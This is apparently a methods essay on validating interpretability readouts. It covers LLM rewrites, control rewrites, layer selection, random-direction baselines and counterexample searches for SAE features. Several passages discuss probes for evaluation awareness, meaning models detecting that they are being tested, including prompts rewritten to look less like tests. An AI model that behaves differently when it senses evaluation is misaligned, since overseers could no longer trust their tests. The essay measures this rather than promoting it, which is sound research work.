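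RATE also assumes that every rewrite changes the attribute as requested, and each double rewrite must succeed twice. If 90% of attempts to add hedges succeed and, independently, 90% of attempts to remove them succeed, only 81% of the comparisons contain the intended contrast, so annotators would have to check both rewrites.

No published study appears to have applied RATE to probe scores or SAE features. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, using a single rewrite and a control. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite 371 role-play prompts to sound less like a test, then scored them with a probe for evaluation awareness on Llama 3.3 70B. The share of prompts that the probe classified as deployment rose from 14.8% to 26.4%. In the control, with randomly perturbed sentences, it was 15.1%, which they take as confirmation that targeted rewriting caused the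 increase.

The comparison is unfair because the rewrites were selected for high probe scores and the control sentences were not. For each prompt, Xiong and colleagues generated seven rewrites and kept the one with the highest probe score, or the original if none scored higher, so a prompt's score could never fall. If the seven rewrites' scores were normally distributed around the original's, the best would be about 1.35 standard deviations above it on average. A fair control would use seven rewrites of each prompt that keep its test-like character, with the highest-scoring one selected in the same way.

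### Control rewrites

Control rewrites, which sound just as sure as the originals, offer a simpler way to remove the rewriter's effect. Subtracting the control's fall from the hedged version's fall gives

(original − hedged) − (original − control) = control − hedged

The original text cancels out, as it does in RATE. It's still worth scoring, because the difference between its score and the control's measures how much of the raw result came from rewriting.

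The control should involve about as much editing as the hedge. *Compared to What?* measures the share of tokens that the targeted edit changed and asks for a paraphrase that changes the same share, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts fail, it uses the closest paraphrase that doesn't exceed the target. This fallback is cautious when the aim is to show that an apparent effect is no larger than the baseline. Someone who wants to show that a probe does track certainty needs to err toward more editing, because a control with too little leaves part of the rewriter's effect in the estimate.

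A control must leave the concept unchanged as well as match the amount of editing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that a two-word edit can change what a writer is committed to, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave that commitment unchanged. They tested whether language-model judges detect scientific claims that go beyond their evidence. Their controls changed only features such as register, clause order or formatting, and they deliberately did not count hedging among these features. People rather than models decided which edits changed the claim.

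Their results suggest that a language model would be poor at checking control rewrites. At settings where the judges kept the same verdict for 94.5% of the control edits, they changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. They were also worse at detecting that a claim had become more definite, for example by losing a hedge, than at detecting that it covered more cases. Such a judge might therefore miss a control rewrite that drops an "I think".

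RATE doesn't need a separate control instruction, and its two rewrites involve the same kind of request. Control rewrites are edited only once, so they lose less information, and they can be made to any length. Both methods are worth running on part of the data. In the bridge example, the twice-rewritten confident sentences should score about the same as the controls, and a large gap would mean that at least one method's assumptions have failed.

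### Splitting the bridge result

We can now divide up the original fall of 1.5. Suppose the makers of the probe produce four versions of every sentence, with these invented average scores:

| Version | Example | Average score | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "The bridge opened in 1932" | 2.1 | |
| Control rewrite | "In 1932 the bridge opened" | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Lengthened control | "It was in the year 1932 that the bridge first opened" | 1.2 | 0.3 |
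| Hedged rewrite | "The bridge probably opened in 1932, though I am not sure" | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Rewriting accounts for 0.6, length for 0.3 and certainty for 0.6. The probe seems to respond to certainty, but less than half as strongly as the first experiment suggested.

If human checks find that only 90% of the hedged rewrites sound less sure, the effect of a successful hedge is 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67. The three parts then add up to 1.57, which is more than the measured fall because it estimates the fall if every hedge had worked. This correction assumes that failed hedges score 1.2, like the lengthened controls. If they were short and scored 1.5, the successful ones would have to average 0.5 for the overall average to be 0.6, and the effect would be 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7.

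The split also depends on the controls sounding exactly as sure as the originals. If they sound slightly less sure, some of the effect of certainty is counted in the 0.6 for rewriting. An error of 0.1 is small next to the total of 1.5, but it's a sixth of the estimated effect of certainty. *VoirDire* (2026) derives a similar relationship for a method that uses rewrites to find how irrelevant features affect language-model judges' scores. The bound on the method's error is proportional to the size of the rewriting errors divided by the strength of the signal.

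Another assumption is that the rewriter's habits are the same in all three kinds of rewrite. A model asked to express doubt may write in a chattier style than one asked to rephrase a fact, and the difference in style would be counted as part of the effect of certainty. Some of the 0.3 may also come from the stiffness of the lengthened control, which the hedged sentence doesn't share. If so, a natural eleven-word control would score higher than 1.2, and the effect of certainty would be larger than 0.6.

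The order of the steps matters here, as it does in the crossed design. Suppose people wrote the eleven-word confident sentences that scored 1.6 in that design. Lengthening the originals by hand then lowers the score by 0.5, so length accounts for 0.5 instead of 0.3. Having the model rewrite them at that length lowers the score to the same 1.2, so rewriting accounts for 0.4 instead of 0.6. The effect of certainty is still 0.6 because the last step is the same. But this is the effect of hedging in eleven-word sentences written by this rewriter, and it might differ in short sentences written by people.

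That last 0.6 is also whatever remains after subtracting rewriting and length, so it includes any response to the particular words of the hedge.

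## Choosing the readout, the controls and the number of wordings

In the invented bridge experiment, a fall of 0.6 remained that may be due to certainty. That figure depends on the method for turning activations into scores and on the instruction given to the rewriter. Trying many layers and instructions and reporting only the best result would probably make it too large.

### From activations to a reported number

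Researchers have to choose

- the layer that supplies the activations
- the token position, or a rule for pooling several positions
- the score, including the method of fitting the probe's direction
- the threshold, if they want a label such as "confident" rather than a number.

With 32 layers, four pooling rules and two fitting methods, there are 256 possible readouts before anyone sets a threshold.

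The choice of layer and token position can change a conclusion. Heidari and colleagues tested an evaluation-awareness direction in Nemotron3-49B. At the last token, its AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers but only about 0.5 in later ones. When the readout was averaged over all tokens, however, the middle layers did separate evaluation prompts from ordinary ones.

The fitting method usually matters less, but not always. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared logistic regression with a difference of averages on medical questions. The two performed about equally in most registers, but in the "note" register the difference of averages had an AUROC 0.070 higher at the last token of the question and 0.118 higher at the first token of the answer.

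Thresholds may not transfer to new kinds of text. Suppose the certainty probe classifies a sentence as confident if it scores above 1.3. If every sentence in doctors' letters scores 1.5 lower than a similar sentence about a bridge, the probe will classify nearly all of them as unsure. The AUROC within the letters won't reveal this, because it depends only on how the probe ranks their sentences.

### The best of 32 layers

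Many researchers test every layer and report the best one. If they choose that layer using the same texts that supply the final result, part of its advantage over the other layers is due to chance.

Suppose the certainty probe contains no information at all, and its makers test it on 42 confident and 42 hedged sentences about different bridges. The AUROC at one layer then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

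√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀)) = √(85 / 21,168) = 0.063

where *n₁* and *n₀* are the numbers of confident and hedged sentences. If the 32 layers gave independent results, the best would average 0.63. If the makers also accept a reversed ranking, so that 0.37 counts as 0.63, the best would average 0.65.

Real layers aren't independent, so it's safer to measure the inflation from choosing the best layer than to calculate it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested whether the activations of four Polish language models separate 42 famous names from 42 invented ones. Brzezinka also shuffled the labels at least 1,000 times and reran the whole analysis each time, including the choice of layer. With shuffled labels, the best layer's AUROC averaged about 0.65, and the 95th percentile was between 0.70 and 0.74. An AUROC of 0.70 on the real labels would therefore have been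 weak evidence that the activations separate the two groups.

The real probes reached 0.99 or more, and still averaged 0.977 to 0.993 when Brzezinka chose the layer using half of the names and tested it on the other half. But on a harder task, predicting which famous athletes the smallest model could describe correctly, the best layer's AUROC was 0.584. This is above the chance level of 0.5 but below the 0.677 that a single shuffle of the labels gave.

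A similar check would help with the probes in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026). Across 20 models, the best layer's AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.86, and the average over all layers ranged from 0.46 to 0.66. The paper takes a large gap between the two as a sign that the signal is confined to particular layers. But picking the highest of many noisy values also creates a gap, so without a shuffled-label comparison we can't tell how much of it is due to chance.

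Choosing the layer on the same data used to score it often inflates the result only slightly when the signal is strong. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best layer on one set of texts and measured its AUROC on another, and the result was within 0.006 of the AUROC at their preset layer. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on separate data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer that had appeared to beat the model's output did worse than the output when the layer was chosen this way.

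The obvious remedy is to choose the layer on data that won't be used for the result. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by cross-validation on the training texts, keeping both members of each pair on the same side of every split. Separating them can badly distort the estimate. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), Yen first separated the pairs, so each test text had a near-copy in the training set with the opposite label. Accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance, and rose to 56% after Yen kept the pairs together.

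Even a layer chosen fairly may not work on other texts. In Yen's study, layer 20 had a higher held-out accuracy than layer 28 (88% versus 82%) but a much lower AUROC on a new task (0.63 versus 0.98). Counterfactual pairs may also be so easy that good and bad layers score alike. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found AUROCs near 1 at every layer on such pairs, while on more mixed text the best layer beat the last one by 0.9 to 6.0 points.

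### Control tasks

A flexible probe can also score well by learning the task itself, even if the model doesn't represent the concept. With enough parameters and training texts, it can memorise which words go with which labels.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this. For probes that identify parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "bridge" might always be an adverb. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They call this a *control task*, and they call the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task *selectivity*.

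| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the model's second layer (96.6%) but more selective (31.4).

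Low selectivity can come from the activations rather than the probe, because the random tags depend only on the word, and activations contain plenty of information about which word the model is processing. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

Random labels are more informative when they are assigned according to a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict when transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations from the same position the same random label, and another shuffles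 the real labels within each position. A version of the first control for the certainty probe could give all sentences with the same number of words the same random label. If the probe learned those labels easily, it could use length as a shortcut.

Shuffling labels across the whole dataset is a much weaker test. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a probe predicted with a balanced accuracy of 0.97 which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow. With shuffled labels it scored about 0.50, but simple surface features of the prompts alone gave about 0.80. The paper rightly compares the probe with 0.80 rather than 0.50.

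### Two controls for a fixed direction

Many researchers build a direction from one set of texts and apply it unchanged to another, as with the evaluation-awareness direction built from 16 pairs of prompts. Such a direction can't have been fitted to the labels of the test texts, so we need to know how well a meaningless direction would do on them.

One control repeats the construction with shuffled labels. For a direction made from *n* pairs of activations *aᵢ* and *bᵢ*, it is

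d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

where each *sᵢ* is +1 or −1 at random. For the bridge probe, this means swapping the "confident" and "hedged" labels in about half of the pairs before taking the average.

The other control is a direction drawn at random, without information about the concept. Random directions have an average AUROC of about 0.5, but only because every direction that scores 0.9 has an opposite that scores 0.1. How widely their scores vary is therefore more important than the average. This weakens the random-direction control that Heidari and colleagues used, since we'd expect an average near 0.5 in any case.

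Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, explains why a random direction can separate two groups of texts. Let *δ* be the difference between the groups' average activations, *Σ* the covariance within a group, and *D* the number of dimensions. Along a random direction, the squared gap between the groups is |δ|²/*D* on average. The variance within a group is tr(Σ)/*D*, where tr(Σ) adds up the variances in all the dimensions. *D* cancels, which leaves

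(gap / standard deviation)² ≈ |δ|² / tr(Σ)

Random directions can therefore separate the groups even when there are many dimensions. If the groups differ in format, topic and length, *δ* is large and many directions will separate them.

This effect can be large. Yen altered a year in each of 176 biographies and asked a model to split the texts into separate claims. The model sometimes copied the altered year and sometimes restored the true one. A probe trained on other conflicts between a text and a model's memory separated 108 restored claims from 62 copied ones with an AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer. But at the same layer, the middle 95% of random directions had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91.

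After correcting for testing 21 layers, Yen found that only the last one beat the random directions, and that result depended on how the random directions were drawn. The corrected p-value was 0.02 when every direction was equally likely and 0.15 when the directions followed the covariance of the claims' activations. Even an AUROC of 0.98 is therefore borderline evidence here.

Noël applied both controls to published directions for evaluation awareness. The test texts were real user requests and multiple-choice questions about testing. A classifier that only counted words could separate the two with an AUROC of 0.993. Devbunova's probe had a similar problem with format. The shuffled-label direction reached 70% to 116% of the published score, depending on the model and prompt layout. No model's published direction beat its control by two standard deviations under both layouts.

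### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Noël's main experiment, in a single-author preprint from August 2026, measures how much a probe's result depends on the wording of the prompts used to build it. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, then paired each of the first six with each of the second to make 36 pairs. The task text was the same in every pair. For each pair, Noël subtracted the average activation under the ordinary-use framing from the average under the evaluation framing, and tested the resulting direction on 400 other prompts.

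The score for a model was its largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer. Researchers have used this score to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested, so Noël computed its correlation with the logarithm of model size for four Qwen2.5 models. These three results use the same evaluation framing, in which supervisors are monitoring a trial:

| Deployment framing | Correlation with model size |
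|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an application | −0.02 |
| A private, everyday chat | −0.82 |

Awareness would appear to rise with size if only the first framing were used, and to fall if only the third were. Across all 36 combinations, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two published studies report correlations of opposite sign, and both fall within this range.

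Noël split the test prompts in half and estimated the trend separately on each half. The two sets of 36 slopes had a correlation of 0.776, or 0.874 after adjusting for the smaller samples. The framings therefore produced repeatable differences, even though a correlation based on four models is normally too noisy to interpret.

The directions also depended on the framing. Two directions built from the same framings but different halves of the task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different framings had a cosine similarity of 0.3749, or an angle of about 68 degrees.

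### What more framings can fix

Noël analysed the scores with *generalizability theory*, which divides the variance in a measurement among its sources. In education, these sources might be raters, test questions and occasions (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025). In Noël's analysis, they were models, framings, test items and the interactions between them. Consistent differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance.

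The reliability of a comparison between models, averaged over *k* framings and *n* blocks of items, is

Eρ² = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘf/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/kn)

The numerator, *σ²ₘ*, is the variance between models. *σ²ₘf* and *σ²ₘᵢ* measure how much the ranking of the models changes with the framing and the items, and *σ²ᵣ* is the remaining variance. A value of 1 would mean the ranking was perfectly reliable.

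With one framing and one block of items, the reliability was 0.018. Adding items shrinks only the terms divided by *n*, so with one framing the reliability can't exceed 0.021. Adding framings raises it towards 0.541, which is still below the common standard of 0.80 because the models differed so little. If they differed as much as published results suggest, about nine framings would be enough to reach 0.80.

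These coefficients are very uncertain because the main analysis covers only four models, too few to estimate reliably how much models vary. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a similar coefficient of 0.251 for a set of safety benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. When Noël repeated the analysis on two other model families, models accounted for 3.2% of the variance in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2. The 36 combinations were also designed, not randomly sampled from the prompts that researchers write, and a less varied set would probably have produced smaller differences.

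Like wording, implementation details are a hidden choice. Noël tried 12 implementations that fit the same published description but differed in, for example, which tokens they dropped and how they encoded line breaks. The choice of implementation accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source.

### Why one rewriting prompt isn't enough

A pipeline with one rewriting prompt has the same limitation as a study with one framing. A thousand hedged sentences from one prompt give a precise estimate of how the probe responds to that prompt's hedges, but little evidence of how it would respond to hedges from another prompt.

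The parallel isn't exact, because Noël varied text that the tested model read, while a rewriting prompt affects that model only through the finished sentences. Those sentences also vary more than Noël's texts did. In Noël's work, a single task text recovered almost the whole direction for a framing (a cosine of 0.9925), but with another group's more varied prompts, one item gave a cosine of only 0.138. More rewrites therefore help at first, but averaging over them can't remove a pattern they all share.

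Rerunning the same prompt with a new random seed doesn't test this either. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge model that gave 20 responses exactly the same scores in two runs. Its measured reliability was a perfect 1.000, and would have been even if its judgements had been bad.

Wording doesn't always matter this much. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), the choice among three prompting strategies contributed little variance compared with other sources. But a researcher who has used only one prompt can't tell how much its wording affected the results.

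### A thousand texts that are worth 182

Suppose researchers testing the bridge probe ask an LLM for ten hedged rewrites of each of 100 sentences. These 1,000 rewrites aren't independent tests. If the probe responds unusually strongly to a hedge in one sentence, perhaps because the bridge is famous, it will probably do so in all ten rewrites of that sentence.

The *within-source correlation*, *ρ*, measures this similarity. It is the share of the variance in the paired differences that lies between sources rather than between rewrites of the same source. For *S* sources with *m* rewrites each, the effective sample size is

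n_eff = Sm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If rewrites of the same source have a correlation of 0.5, 10 rewrites of each of 100 sources are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 182 independent texts. More rewrites of those sources could raise this to at most 100 / 0.5 = 200, whereas one rewrite each of 1,000 different sources would be equivalent to 1,000.

Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 1 between sources and also 1 between rewrites of the same source. Treating all 1,000 texts as independent would then give a 95% interval of 0.6 ± 0.09 for the effect of certainty, when the correct interval is 0.6 ± 0.21.

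The simplest remedy is to average the ten differences for each source, then calculate the uncertainty from the 100 averages. A *cluster bootstrap* does much the same by repeatedly drawing whole sources at random, with all their rewrites. Accounting for clustering makes little difference when few sources contribute more than one text. In one of Yen's comparisons, the 67 positive examples came from 63 people, and the interval was 0.866 to 0.939 with clustering and 0.863 to 0.940 without it.

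### Wordings are a sample too

Averaging by source still treats the rewriting instructions as the only ones of interest. Herbert Clark criticised the same mistake in psychology in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Researchers would test people on a small sample of words and draw conclusions about language in general, but their statistics allowed only for variation between people. Forster and Dickinson later simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for only one source of variation gave at least ten times as many false positives as intended.

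For the bridge probe, the variance of the average effect is roughly

σ²ₛ/S + σ²_w/W + σ²ₑ/SW

where *S* is the number of sources, *W* is the number of instructions, and each instruction is used once on every source. The three variances are between sources, between instructions, and what remains. Suppose the effect varies between instructions with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the other two standard deviations are 1 as before. With ten instructions, the result is about 0.6 ± 0.28. If all ten rewrites of each source came from a single instruction, it would be 0.6 ± 0.62, so we couldn't rule out zero. In practice, the makers wouldn't know this, because one instruction gives no information about how much instructions vary.

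Sources and instructions should both be random effects in a single model, rather than analyzed separately. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* recommends this for participants and stimuli because separate analyses of each still produce too many false positives.

### A procedure

For the certainty probe, a reasonable design would use 130 source sentences.

1. Use 30 of the sources to choose the layer, token position, fitting method and threshold. Record the choices before scoring the other 100, and keep all versions of a source together.
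2. Write at least five hedging instructions and choose three rewriters from different model families, excluding the model under test. Give every source to each of the 15 combinations.
3. For every hedged rewrite, have the same rewriter produce a control rewrite of about the same length. Check a random sample of both kinds with human readers.
4. Subtract the score of each hedged rewrite from that of its control. Report the average difference for each instruction and rewriter as well as the overall average.
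5. Repeat the analysis with shuffled labels and with random directions, including the choice of layer, and report the spread of the results.
6. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling both sources and instructions, or fit a model with random effects for both. Three rewriters are too few to estimate how much rewriters vary in general, so show their results separately.

The 15 combinations shouldn't count as 15 independent wordings, because each instruction appears three times and each rewriter five times. Noël found that treating the 36 crossed framings as independent raised the estimated reliability from 0.257 to 0.629.

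## Searching for counterexamples to a feature's label

The tests so far use texts that researchers choose in advance, which may not include any on which a readout fails. A language model can search for such texts instead. It reads passages that activate an SAE feature, guesses what triggers the feature, and writes two kinds of text. The first contains the suspected trigger but not the concept named in the feature's label. If the feature activates anyway, the text is a *false positive*. The second is a paraphrase that keeps the concept but avoids the trigger. If the feature does not activate, the paraphrase is a *false negative*.

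For the invented certainty probe, the model might generate the hypothesis that the words "probably" and "not sure" cause low scores. "Nobody says 'probably' about this: the bridge opened in 1932" contains "probably", but the speaker is certain. "Don't quote me, but the bridge opened in 1932" expresses doubt without using either phrase. If the first sentence scored 0.6 and the second 2.1, the probe would be responding to the words rather than the speaker's certainty.

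### Candidates for a reasoning feature

Ma and colleagues (ICML 2026) ran this kind of search on SAE features that supposedly detect reasoning, using 22 configurations. The 14 main ones combined two collections of worked solutions with seven choices of model and layer. The researchers used three other models in six more configurations and ranked the features differently in the last two.

In each configuration, they compared 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 passages of general text, all cut to 64 tokens. They scored each feature on a text by its highest activation at any token, then ranked the features by Cohen's *d* and kept the top 100 as candidates. The candidates' average *d* ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 across the main configurations.

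Those effect sizes are respectable, but the candidates were far from perfect detectors. When Ma and colleagues ranked features by AUROC in one configuration, the top 100 averaged only 0.667. The two collections also produced different lists of candidates. For the Gemma-3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features were on both lists. A feature that detected reasoning in general should be on both, so the small overlap counts against the label "reasoning" even without a counterexample.

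The shortness of the texts may be part of the reason. The word "truncated" in the appendix suggests that the 64 tokens came from the start of each solution. If so, many of the texts would contain a plan ("First, I need to...") and end before most of the working.

### Why an SAE might favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect such features. They write the activation for a reasoning text as

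h = a v₁ + b g

Here *v₁* is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and *g* is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, spread evenly over many other directions. In their simplified SAE, the activity penalty moves every coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than λ/2 to zero.

If *a* and *b* are both 1, *g* is spread over 100 directions, and λ is 0.5, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The other coordinates are typically about 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.25, so nearly all of them become zero. Only about 0.2% of the squared length of *g* remains, although the two parts were about equally large at the start.

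The model assumes that the SAE already has a perpendicular direction for each part, and that reasoning varies evenly in all of them. Ma and colleagues use it to motivate their experiments, and it can't justify much more than that.

### Inserting a few trigger tokens

The first experiment was *token injection*. For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short sequences with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts, then inserted a few of them into ordinary passages. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the start or two pairs at random positions, and classified each feature by the method that had the largest effect.

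These are the totals for the 14 main configurations, where a feature on two lists counts twice:

| Largest effect of an insertion | Cohen's *d* | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 614 (44%) |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 (12%) |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 (18%) |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 364 (26%) |

Ma and colleagues report that token injection activated 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the configuration. Including the configurations in the appendix widens the range to 43% to 96%. These figures include small effects, and a *d* of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.56 if activations are normally distributed. Counting only large effects, the range is 23% to 66%.

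Taking the best of eight methods inflates the effects slightly, but with 500 texts in each condition, chance alone would rarely produce a *d* of 0.2. I'm more concerned about the comparison with untouched passages. Any three extra tokens disrupt a 64-token passage, so a feature that responded to disruption would appear to respond to its trigger. Inserting three random words of similar frequency would be a better control.

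Mean activations can also overstate the effect of the insertions. In one configuration, the mean was 417 for ordinary passages, 550 after a few tokens were inserted and 558 for reasoning texts. The medians were 26, 69 and 144. Insertion therefore closed about 94% of the gap between ordinary passages and reasoning texts when measured by the mean, but only about 36% when measured by the median, probably because a few features with very large activations dominate the means.

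A feature can survive token injection and still detect something shallow. Two of the surviving features responded to the phrase "First, I need to". They probably survived because this phrase is longer than the sequences the researchers inserted.

### The search with Gemini 3 Pro

The 364 features with negligible effects went on to the next stage. Ma and colleagues took at most 20 from each configuration, which left 248, and used Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples:

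1. Gemini sees the feature's top tokens and some strongly activating reasoning texts, with the activation at each token, and proposes what the feature detects.
2. It writes five texts that contain the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the reasoning texts.
3. The researchers run all ten through the model under test and record the feature's highest activation in each.
4. A text without reasoning is a valid false positive if it exceeds 50% of the feature's maximum on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase is a valid false negative if it stays below 5% of that maximum.
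5. The search stops once it has at least three of each kind, or after ten rounds.
6. Gemini reviews the evidence and decides whether the feature is a genuine reasoning feature.

If a feature's maximum is 600, for example, a false positive has to exceed 300 and a false negative has to stay below 30.

Gemini judged none of the 248 features to be genuine, and it was highly confident about 236 of them. The other eight configurations added 126 features with the same result. The search was usually quick, with a median of two rounds. (The appendix gives the number of rounds for only 153 features, which it describes as all of those in the main experiments. Three of them reached the ten-round limit.)

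### What three counterexamples can establish

Three successes of each kind show that counterexamples exist, but not how common they are. Suppose each of Gemini's attempts has an independent 10% chance of succeeding. In ten rounds, Gemini writes 50 texts of each kind, and the chance that at least three texts of a given kind succeed is 89%. A feature whose label holds for 90% of these texts would therefore usually fail the test.

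The number of rounds is more informative. The same feature would produce three false positives among the first ten texts only 7% of the time, so the many features that failed within two rounds were probably much easier to fool than it. Making a fixed number of attempts for every feature and reporting the share that succeed would be better still.

Even that share would apply only to texts written to fool the feature. Someone who wants to use a feature to find reasoning in ordinary chat logs needs to know how often it is wrong there, and sentences like "First, I need to wipe the table" may be rare in those logs. Measuring that error rate requires a random sample of real texts labeled by humans.

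The criteria are also strict. A genuine feature must respond reliably to reasoning, not respond to phrases that merely accompany reasoning, and remain stable when the wording changes. A feature that responds to "First, I need to" fails, but it could still be useful for finding where a model starts to plan. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many features.

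### Checking the counterexamples

Ma and colleagues report no human review of Gemini's texts in the paper or its appendices, but they print examples for 20 features. Some are convincing. One text without reasoning begins "First, I need to catch my breath", and the writer then describes running to the office. One paraphrase adds 7 marbles and 2 marbles to get 9, so it keeps the reasoning but avoids the first-person plan.

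Other counterexamples are doubtful. One text that supposedly contains no reasoning begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated." The writer then works out where to find the recommended pressure and which tyre looks low. Many readers would call that reasoning, in which case the feature activated correctly.

Some paraphrases have the opposite problem. In one original text, a model decides which ethical issues in AI to consider and in what order. The paraphrase just states that the risks are greatest during data collection. This keeps the topic but drops the deliberation, so a genuine reasoning feature should not activate on it.

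Gemini proposed the explanations, wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgement, so the same error about what counts as "reasoning" could affect all three. Blind human ratings of whether each text contains reasoning, like those described earlier for hedged sentences, would show how many counterexamples are valid. Testing a false negative also requires a control paraphrase that changes the wording but keeps the suspected trigger. If the feature doesn't activate on that paraphrase either, losing the trigger doesn't explain the false negative.

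### A positive control

No feature with a known meaning went through the same search, so the result of 0 out of 248 could mean either that none of the features detects reasoning or that the procedure rejects every feature it tests.

The easiest *positive control* is a feature with a known trigger, such as the word "Tuesday". Gemini should be unable to write a text that activates the feature without containing the word, and paraphrases that keep the word should still activate it. If the search finds three counterexamples of each kind, something is wrong with the thresholds or the texts.

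A feature for a single word is much simpler than one for reasoning, so the controls should also include features for concepts with many possible wordings. A feature known to detect French text would be a good choice, because a paraphrase can change every word and still be French. If the search rejected none of 20 such features, we could be 95% confident that it wrongly rejects fewer than about 14% of similar features.

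Tian and colleagues found that some features with near-top interpretability scores fail to respond to many new texts that fit their labels. Those features could easily produce three false negatives even if their labels are broadly right, so wrongly rejecting a label is a realistic worry.

### Scoring a label with generated passages

In a less adversarial test, a language model writes typical examples of a label, and the researcher checks whether they activate the feature. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) used this test on features that help predict whether a clinical trial will finish or end early. One model labeled each feature based on passages that did and didn't activate it. A model then wrote five passages from each label. The *generation AUROC* is the chance that a feature is more active on a passage written for its own label than on one written for another feature's label.

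| Source of the features | Generation AUROC | Names that passed the standard test | Names that passed the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.76 | 46% | 25% |
| Individual neurons | 0.68 | 25% | 7% |
| Random directions | 0.71 | 20% | 4% |

The last two columns come from a separate test, in which a second model received only the feature's name and had to pick out the real passages on which the feature was active. The harder version of the test included passages with weak activation.

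The SAE's generation AUROC is 0.76, only 0.05 higher than the 0.71 for random directions. A random direction responds more to some passages than to others, and a language model can often find a name that partly fits the passages it responds to most. The SAE's advantage is statistically significant, but most of its lead over guessing would remain if its features were meaningless. The harder naming test distinguishes the SAE from random directions more clearly.

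The generation test also can't replace the counterexample search. If we asked a model for typical passages of reasoning, many would contain "First, I need to". A feature for that phrase would score well under the label "reasoning", because the test doesn't vary the phrase and the reasoning independently.

Shen also tried counting the generated passages on which a feature's activation exceeded half its maximum, the cut-off Ma and colleagues used for false positives. On passages written for a different feature, SAE features exceeded it only 2–4% of the time, but neurons and random directions exceeded it 36–66% of the time, so the count was useless for comparing them with the SAE. The cut-off seems reasonable for SAE features, but anyone searching for counterexamples to a neuron's label would need to check how often the neuron exceeds it on unrelated text.

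Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, combine typical examples with near misses. From each proposed label, a language model writes some prompts that should activate the feature and others that are close in meaning but shouldn't. The score is the harmonic mean

score = 2AB / (A + B)

where *A* is the share of the first group that activates the feature and *B* is the share of the second group that doesn't. If a phrase detector labelled "reasoning" had an *A* of 0.9 and a *B* of 0.2, its score would be 0.33, much lower than the ordinary average of 0.55.

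Their program revises a label for up to ten rounds and keeps the best version. Its labels scored an average of 91.4% on 100 features, compared with 78.3% for an earlier method. The program stops when the label passes rather than when it fails, so its stopping rule has the opposite bias to the reasoning study's. Scoring the final label again on new prompts would remove the advantage gained by choosing the best round.

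### Repeatable scores can still be wrong

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tests six of the standard measures of SAE quality. One of them, automated interpretation, resembles Shen's naming test. A model labels a random sample of features, and a second model predicts from each label whether the feature will be active on other passages. Five runs on the same SAE gave an average score of 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin calculates that a difference of 0.016 between two single runs would be reliable.

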